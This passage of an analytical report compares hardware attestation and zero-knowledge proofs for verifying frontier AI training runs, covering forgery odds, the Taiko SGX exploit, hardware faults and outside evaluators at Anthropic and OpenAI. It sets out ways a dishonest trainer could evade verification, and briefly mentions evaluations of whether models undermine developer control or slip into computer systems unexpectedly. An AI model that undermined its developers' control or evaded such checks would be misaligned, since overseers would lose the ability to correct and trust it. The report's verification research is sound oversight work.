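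Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in total. But the auditor needs taps on the whole cluster, and the checks don't cover undeclared clusters.

### Traffic inside a server

Neither the taps nor the network cards capture the NVLink traffic inside a server. Much of this traffic runs through copper, and Cankaya explains that a passive splitter can copy light but not an electrical signal. A copper tap would need either a modified switch chip or an extra device in the cable, and manufacturing could not begin for at least a year.

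A trainer could not hide a frontier run inside one eight-GPU server, because the server would need about 72 years to reach the EU's threshold. A rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink would need only eight years at the same speed per GPU. The tap would also miss more of the declared run's traffic.

Small changes are easier to hide. A server could compute a false gradient and send it to the others. The tap would record what the server sent, so only a proof that happened to check those entries would expose the change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that confidential GPUs could hash the hidden traffic, but current ones lack the necessary interface and speed.

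### Unproved arithmetic and honest faults

Systems such as zkDL have proved the backward pass in fixed-point arithmetic. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues knew of no proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is to prove gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit on a model with at least a million weights, a minimum about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They call this their riskiest milestone and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle.

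Honest trainers can also fail exact checks, because GPUs occasionally produce a wrong bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. When the trainer re-runs an affected step, the results do not match the published roots. If 1,000 steps out of a million contain errors, about ten of the 10,610 challenges in the $326,000 budget would select an affected step.

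The auditor therefore needs a way to tell faults from cheating, but a dishonest trainer could disguise its changes as faults. Cankaya warns that an international agreement could collapse if the parties treated every technical error as a violation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. The forecast depends on proving the backward pass, finding a faster repeatable routine for attention, and matching network traffic to the training values. The physical taps are also new hardware, although using FPGAs would avoid manufacturing a new chip.

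### Prototypes and competing designs

Builders have started with the network hardware. The engineering firm Amodo is testing taps on a rack of H200 GPUs and a method that checks a model's answers by recomputing them, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The article also describes a testbed at the company Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures.

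*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo has also used programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth between machines, which could block large-scale training but allow inference. *Fides*, an open-source version of a traffic-hashing tap, covers only inference. None of these projects has demonstrated the complete protocol on a training run.

No detailed reply to the proposal appears to have been published, but Cankaya's system overview gives proofs a smaller role, treating them as a backup until they mature. Its main plan is to put computers trusted by each side, and by a third party, in an isolated room at the trainer's site. These computers would re-run sampled work and release a result only if they all produced the same one. This avoids the computation needed to generate a proof, but the trainer has to let the other side's computers process its weights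 and data.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a different method, which records encrypted traffic leaving the machines and tests how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. A smaller unexplained portion of the output leaves less room to send out the results of undeclared work.

Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant for one of the proposal's co-authors, who will work on the theory while others build prototypes. The first goal is to prove limits on the compute used for pre-training. If the project fails, the co-author thinks the most likely reason will be that no protocol is both secure and affordable.

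## Does combining the two reduce what must be trusted?

Combining the two can reduce what must be trusted if the attestation and the proof each support the whole claim and the verifier rejects the run when either fails. A forger then has to defeat both. But if the proof depends on something that only the hardware attests to, defeating either one may be enough.

When the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses attested network cards to show that a run took place on a particular cluster, either a stolen card key or a broken zkVM would be enough to fake a run.

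### The odds of forgery

Suppose a trainer has a 5% chance of being able to forge the attestation and a 2% chance of being able to forge the proof, and the two are independent. If the verifier requires both, the chance of a successful forgery is:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If defeating either one is enough, the chance is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069, or 6.9%

That is worse than relying on the attestation alone.

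The 2% reflects the risk of a missing equation, a bug in the software or a new attack on the cryptography, which is larger than the risk from the mathematics of the proof. For proof systems that would secure its blockchain, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) aims for 128-bit security, which means that a forger should need about 2¹²⁸ operations.

The 5% chance of forging the hardware attestation depends heavily on who the trainer is. For a trainer that owns its servers and has a memory interposer, 90% might be more realistic. Requiring both the attestation and the proof would then leave a 1.8% chance of forgery, hardly better than the 2% for the proof alone. If the verifier accepted either one, the chance would be 90.2%.

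The 0.1% figure is too low if a single problem can defeat both kinds of evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a problem, already included in the 5% and the 2%. The chance of forgery when both are required is then about 1.04%, ten times as high. If everything that defeated the proof also defeated the attestation, the chance would be 2%, and the attestation would add nothing.

A flaw in the declared training program could defeat both checks. If the program contains a hidden instruction to load extra data, the attested machine will carry it out and the equations will describe it correctly, so both checks will pass.

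Elliptic curves could be another shared weakness, because both hardware quotes and many zero-knowledge proofs rely on them. On 6 December, Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the Ethereum Foundation considered the system behind some privacy apps vulnerable to today's computers. White, in *Assume it's cooked*, identifies the system as BN254, an elliptic curve used for zero-knowledge proofs, and notes that the foundation did not disclose the weakness or the resources an attack would need. Quotes use different curves, so the warning does not mean that anyone can forge them. A hash-based proof would avoid the shared dependence on elliptic curves.

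The attestation and the proof must also be about the same run. Otherwise, a trainer could present a genuine attestation of one model with a valid proof about another. The verifier can prevent this by requiring both to contain the same commitments to the program, the data, and the initial and final weights.

### Secrecy and honest failures

Allen and colleagues list three properties that trusted computing can offer: integrity, confidentiality and availability. Requiring both kinds of evidence strengthens only integrity.

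Combining the two weakens secrecy because both the attested machine and the proving system handle the data and weights. If their chances of leaking are independent, at 5% and 2%, the chance that at least one leaks is 6.9%. When a trainer owns all the machines, an interposer it installs doesn't threaten its own secrets, but could expose training data supplied by a publisher.

An honest trainer faces a similar problem, because the verifier rejects the run if either system malfunctions. With malfunction rates of 5% and 2%, 6.9% of honest runs would fail. A hardware failure would be harder to fix, because the trainer can redo a failed proof but cannot get a quote today for what a machine loaded three months ago.

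Accepting any two of three pieces of evidence makes honest failures much rarer. Suppose a trainer can offer an attestation with a 5% chance of failure and two independently designed proofs with a 2% chance each. The chance that at least two fail is:

0.05 × (1 − 0.98²) + 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.0024, or 0.24%

If these figures apply to both forgery and malfunction, the chance of forgery rises from 0.1% to 0.24%, but the chance of rejecting an honest run falls from 6.9% to 0.24%. Having three systems handle the data also raises the chance of a leak to 8.8%.

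### Rollups with several kinds of prover

Some blockchain rollups already combine enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum's main chain and reports the results to a contract on that chain. The contract holds users' money and should release it only if the evidence is valid.

An early proposal, *2FA zk-rollups using SGX*, would have added an SGX check to rollups based on zero-knowledge proofs, in case the proofs had soundness bugs. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin later suggested combining an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof and an "optimistic" mechanism, and accepting a result when two of the three approve it. The optimistic mechanism lets a result stand unless someone successfully challenges it. If the enclave and the proof agree, the result is final at once. If only one of them approves it,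 the result can be challenged for seven days.

The rollup Taiko requires two proofs for every result, chosen from four kinds: two from SGX programs based on different versions of Ethereum's software, and two from the zkVMs SP1 and RISC Zero. L2BEAT's independent assessment, *Taiko Alethia*, reports that at least one proof has had to come from a zkVM since an upgrade on 3 August 2026. Under an earlier rule, L2BEAT noted, the two SGX programs could approve a result without any zero-knowledge proof. A flaw in SGX, or in the way Taiko checked its quotes, could affect both programs. If each had a 5% chance of failure, such a shared flaw would put the chance of both failing closer to 5% than to the 0.25% expected if they were independent.

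On 22 June, six weeks before the upgrade, an attacker used forged SGX evidence to steal about $1.7 million from Taiko. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes. A public code repository contained the private key that identifies Taiko as the publisher of its enclave program, and the contract that checked quotes accepted enclaves in debug mode, which lets the machine's owner read their memory.

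Debug mode does not change a program's measurement, so the attacker could run the approved program in debug mode, obtain a genuine quote and register the enclave with Taiko. The attacker then extracted the enclave's signing key without breaking Intel's chip and used it to approve transfers that had never happened.

Taiko stopped producing blocks and urged users to withdraw their money, according to The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*. L2BEAT recorded no updates to the rollup's state for seven and a half days.

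Taiko's *Proving System* now lists five acceptable pairs: either SGX program with either zkVM, or the two zkVMs together. Every pair includes a zkVM, so an attacker with forged SGX evidence would also have to defeat one. That may be possible, since SP1 had a flaw in 2025 serious enough to start a dispute over how openly its developer had handled it (Blockworks, *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*).

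The rule does not require an enclave, so a weakness shared by the two zkVMs could still defeat it. Both have commonly used the BN254 curve to compress their proofs for Ethereum. If Taiko's versions still do, a practical attack on that curve could break both zkVMs, and a pair of one SGX proof and one zkVM proof would then depend on SGX alone.

Users also have to trust whoever can change the rules. According to L2BEAT, four of the five members of Taiko's security council can replace Taiko's contracts immediately in an emergency. In training attestation, whoever controls the verifier's software would have similar power.

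Base, a rollup developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepts a result with only one of the two kinds of evidence. An enclave in Amazon's cloud normally recomputes the transactions and signs the result. Anyone can use a zero-knowledge proof to overturn a false result and claim the submitter's deposit. A result with one kind of evidence settles after five days, and a result with both settles after one day. A false result with a forged enclave signature can therefore settle if nobody challenges it within five days.

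### Four ways to combine evidence about training

A full proof of a frontier training run still takes far too much computation for a verifier to require one alongside the attestation. The table compares four other combinations.

| Combination | Assumption removed | Assumption that remains | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from several vendors | One particular vendor's chips are secure | The trainer cannot attack all the vendors' chips | Different chips can reproduce the same results |
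| Attestation for every step, proofs for a sample | The chips would expose widespread changes | The chips would expose a few altered steps | The proofs are sound and the trainer cannot predict the sample |
| Attestation now, proof on dispute | The chips are right even when someone disputes the run | The chips are right when nobody does | Someone will notice a false claim, and the trainer can still prove what happened |
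| Zero-knowledge proof about a quote | The verifier will keep the machine's identity secret | The quote is genuine | The proof is sound and covers every necessary check |

#### Several vendors

Automata Network's *Strengthening Optimistic Rollups Using TEEs* suggests a committee of Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves. If each had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of all three failing would be 0.0125%. But the TEE.fail researchers attacked both Intel and AMD machines with a memory interposer, so a trainer that can break one can probably break the other. The Amazon enclave would add more protection because it runs in Amazon's data centres, where the trainer has no physical access.

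Each vendor's hardware must also check the whole computation. In a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, an attested training job relies on both chips, so breaking either can be enough to defeat the attestation. Repeating a $100 million run on another vendor's hardware would roughly double the cost. The other hardware could replay a sample of steps instead, but it would probably miss a small change.

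#### Attestation with sampled proofs

Suppose a trainer has altered 1% of the steps, and the verifier asks for full proofs of 300 steps chosen at random from the attested record. The sample has about a 95% chance of including an altered step. To succeed, the trainer must be able to forge the attestation, and must either escape the sample or be able to forge the proofs:

0.05 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.0035, or 0.35%

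If the trainer has altered only one step in a million, the chance of forgery stays at about 5%.

#### Attestation with a proof on dispute

Base can use disputes because its transactions are public, so anyone can recompute a result and see that it is wrong. In training, the data and weights are often secret, and a verifier may have no reason to suspect a false record. If a false run has a 50% chance of being disputed, the chance of forgery is:

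0.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.026, or 2.6%

Polyhedra, a zero-knowledge software company, describes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a user who loses money because an operator ran a model dishonestly can use a proof to claim compensation from the operator's deposit. The user's loss is a reason to investigate, but a regulator might see no comparable sign that a training record was false.

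The verifier could dispute steps at random, but this would be the same as asking for a sample of proofs. Either way, each dispute would have to cover a small part of the run, and the trainer would need to keep the relevant data and checkpoints until the deadline for disputes passed.

#### A proof that hides the machine

A quote can reveal which chip a trainer used and how up to date its firmware is. A military laboratory might not want a rival state to know either. The laboratory could withhold the quote and instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid quote for the declared program, and that the quote contains the hash of the key that signed the training record.

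This protects the laboratory's privacy but makes forgery easier, since forging either the quote or the proof is enough. With the original figures, the chance of forgery rises from 5% for the quote alone to 6.9%. *TEE-as-Verifier for BitVM-style bridges*, a design for a Bitcoin bridge, similarly lists both the soundness of its proof system and the enclave vendor's attestation among the things users must trust.

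The proof also has to cover everything a careful verifier would check in the quote. In Taiko's case, a proof that Intel had certified the signing key and that the measurement matched would have been valid even though the enclave was in debug mode. BlockSec recommends rejecting debug mode and checking the program's measurement, publisher, product number and security version. The proof must also show that Intel had not revoked the machine's certificate.

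In a large run, hiding the quotes would also hide whether one stolen key had signed many of them. The proof must therefore show that each server's quote came from a different chip, which it can do without identifying the chips.

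## What does a frontier training run demand that neither approach yet provides?

Attestation and proofs both suit a run that follows one fixed program on one kind of machine from start to finish. But a frontier run stops thousands of times, and its developers change the code and data while it is underway. It often ends with a stage in which the model generates its own training data.

### Restarts and changes of plan

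At the failure rate Meta reported for its Prometheus cluster, a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about 4,600 times. In an attested run, a replacement server has to start a confidential virtual machine and pass attestation before it can join. If this added a minute to every restart, the run would lose about three days. The verifier also needs a rule about replacements, because a trainer could spend months tampering with a spare server and then swap it in after a failure.

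Unlike a complete zero-knowledge proof, the sampled-proof design depends on which server did the work, because it matches recorded network traffic to the numbers in the run. Software on the trainer's servers assigns data to connections at start-up, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not settled how an auditor could check that assignment without trusting those servers. They suggest that the recording device publish its own version of the assignment, and that the auditor reject the run if it differs from the servers' version. Each restart could create a new assignment to compare.

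Trainers also change the data and settings during a run. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta increased the batch size in stages and adjusted the mix of data, adding more recent web pages towards the end. A trainer cannot commit at the start to data that does not exist yet. It could instead publish an amendment before each change, with a hash of the new data or program and the step at which it takes effect. Someone would have to examine every amendment, since a harmful change could otherwise enter the run with valid signatures.

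Changing the training code creates more work when using proofs. Developers write training programs in PyTorch or JAX, but the sampled-proof design needs a structured description of each step, and converting the code reliably is still an open problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a converter's mistakes to make honest proofs fail rather than let false ones pass. That would protect the verifier, but a trainer in the middle of a $100 million run would still have to stop and find the mistake.

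### Hardware errors that look like tampering

Engineers call unreported chip errors silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of about 10 million GPU-hours, assuming one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A 67-day run of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 26 million GPU-hours. At the same error rate, that raises the range to between 260 and 2,600.

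The assumed rates come from two 2021 papers by engineers at Google and Meta. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that the companies' earlier observations came from CPU clusters, so they may not apply to GPUs. It also reports that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, so silent corruption caused about six, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google's Gemini team estimated one such event every week or two.

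The rate in Meta's count is 35 to 350 times lower than the assumed rate. GPUs may be more reliable than the CPU figures suggest, or most errors may disrupt training too little for anyone to notice. The second possibility is worse for proofs, because even a harmless error can make an exact check fail.

Existing defences against silent data corruption mostly aim to protect the model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected errors into the matrix arithmetic of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step. This method would leave many harmless errors in the record. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that an error's size does not reliably predict its harm, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. Running every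 computation twice would catch more errors but roughly double the computation required.

An attested GPU signs a record of a faulty step as it would a correct one, so an honest trainer passes, but the verifier learns nothing about the fault. A complete proof fails at the faulty step, and by the time the prover reaches that step, the trainer may have continued training from the result for months. The verifier could accept a limited number of exceptions and restrict how far each may move the weights. But if it allowed 1,000 exceptions, a dishonest trainer could use them for 1,000 undeclared updates.

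Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ask whether statistics could separate faults from tampering, assuming that real errors are random and independent of earlier ones. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) casts doubt on that independence. It studies machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, and reports that silent errors usually come from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions. A defective machine can therefore produce many errors. An auditor could trace mismatches to particular machines and test them, but a dishonest trainer could keep a defective server and blame it for deliberate changes.

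### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router scores the experts (sub-networks) for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones, eight in the case of Kimi K2. Attestation can treat the router like any other part of the program. Replay checks and proofs are harder to apply because rounding can change which experts are chosen. If the two candidates for the last place score 0.2501 and 0.2499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through different weights. Allowing a small error in the final result would not fix this.

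To cover mixture-of-experts models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add a commitment to the router's choices at every step, a fixed rule for breaking ties and a proof that the chosen experts had the highest scores. The choices also determine which server receives which token, so the auditor needs them to interpret the recorded traffic. The computation needed for the proof depends mainly on how many weights are in use. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token. Proving one of its training steps would take more computation than for an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, but much less than for one that used a trillion for every token.

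Reinforcement learning is harder to attest because the trainer cannot commit to the data in advance. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A record of this process has to include the version of the weights that produced each answer, the random seed and the scoring method. If another model gives the scores, that model's training history has to be verified too. Some methods also ignore an update when the model has already moved too far from its earlier version, so a proof has to check that condition.

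With attestation, the attested group must include the servers that generate and score the answers, as well as those that update the weights. With proofs, at zkLLM's speed for a 13-billion-weight model, one A100 would take about 25 years to prove a million answers of 2,048 tokens, before proving any of the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers. If the model searches the web during an exercise, the trainer would also have to save the results, because the same search may return different ones later.

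They describe these changes as additions to their design rather than a redesign. That seems fair for mixture-of-experts models, but reinforcement learning weakens one of the design's basic assumptions, that the dataset is fixed before training begins.

### Several sites and chip makers

Signatures work over any distance, so attestation can cover a run in several data centres if the trainer encrypts the traffic between them. But the verifier then relies on the physical security of every site. The sampled-proof design needs a recording device on every link between servers, including long-distance links that another company may control. The records from different sites must also be consistent despite delays and slightly unsynchronised clocks.

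Companies also use chips from several makers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a company's computing log with NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. A company might train on one kind and generate answers for reinforcement learning on another. In an attested run, the verifier would have to trust each maker and handle its certificates and firmware. NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add and round numbers differently, so for exact proofs of floating-point arithmetic, engineers currently have to write separate equations for each and test them against the real chip.

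### How outsiders check developers now

The latest arrangements for checking frontier developers rely on people. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, what it calls employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories that include customer data and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

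METR's November report examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

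On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and will examine, among other questions, whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

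Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise of employee-level access.

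Six companies, including both of these, have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### What attestation could add

A few evaluators cannot watch 100,000 GPUs, so they depend heavily on records from the developer's own systems. Suppose METR receives 50 checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run. A signed chain of records would help METR confirm that the checkpoints came from that run, in that order, and that the developer had not left out any training between them. The records could also link the model METR tested to the one the developer later released.

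Attestation could also support public claims whose evidence is secret. A company might prove that a run used fewer than 10²⁷ operations without revealing the exact number or the architecture. Readers could then check the claim even if the evaluators had to redact the figures behind it.

A record can establish which exercises and scoring program a run used, but people would still have to read them to judge whether they rewarded deception. Attestation of declared machines cannot reveal an undeclared run, but interviews may. When a check fails, an investigator may need to test the server and question the engineers to determine whether the cause was a fault or fraud.

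Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because it has close social ties to the company, too few staff and only the authority Anthropic allows it. Evidence that anyone can verify would reduce reliance on METR's word, but it would not give METR the power to stop a run. Someone independent would still have to approve the training program and inspect the servers.

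### Demand from laws and commitments

None of these arrangements requires attested or proved training. The EU's compute threshold still relies on developers' own reports. The companies in the White House accord have promised minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, which is a different task from documenting how a model was made. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, which is a standard for outside evaluators and doesn't cover evidence from machines.

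Rules to slow AI development could create more demand for attestation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Checking compliance would still rely largely on people. In September, Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key step in making such commitments verifiable.

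Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their computing and let auditors check how much goes into making models more capable. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that meant 6% of a fleet of a million H100s, those 60,000 GPUs could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B needed. Auditors could therefore use such a log to detect a large shift in a company's priorities and still miss a substantial training run.

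In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, thinks that without better tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. On that view, technical verification would mainly allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

### When each option could be ready

| Option | Forecast | Source of forecast | What would be ready |
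|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPUs | Available now | Already on sale | Attestation of a server, or of a rack with Vera Rubin |
| Sampled proofs with network hardware | About 36 months, or mid-2029 | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, June 2026 | Proof of concept for pre-training without mixture of experts |
| Security hardware built into AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years, or 2029 to 2033 | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | Wide use, after older chips become obsolete |
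| Purpose-built verification chips | 6 to 10 years, or 2032 to 2036 | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, June 2026 | Chips installed across clusters and available to regulators |

Confidential GPUs are clearly ahead of zero-knowledge proofs, but attesting a frontier run would still require fast protected traffic between servers, and probably new processors that can withstand memory interposers, which are not yet available.

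The forecasts for proofs and purpose-built chips come from the same paper, which argues for proofs. Its 36-month forecast for proofs ends with a proof of concept, while its six-to-ten-year forecast for chips includes design, formal checking, manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. The low end of Petrie and Aarne's range for built-in security hardware is about the same as the forecast for proofs, so the advantage of proofs may be smaller than the paper suggests.

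The 36 months also exclude the extensions to other kinds of training and to several sites, and the costs are for a 2024 model. If the computation used in frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs in mid-2029 will use about 125 times as much as those in mid-2026.
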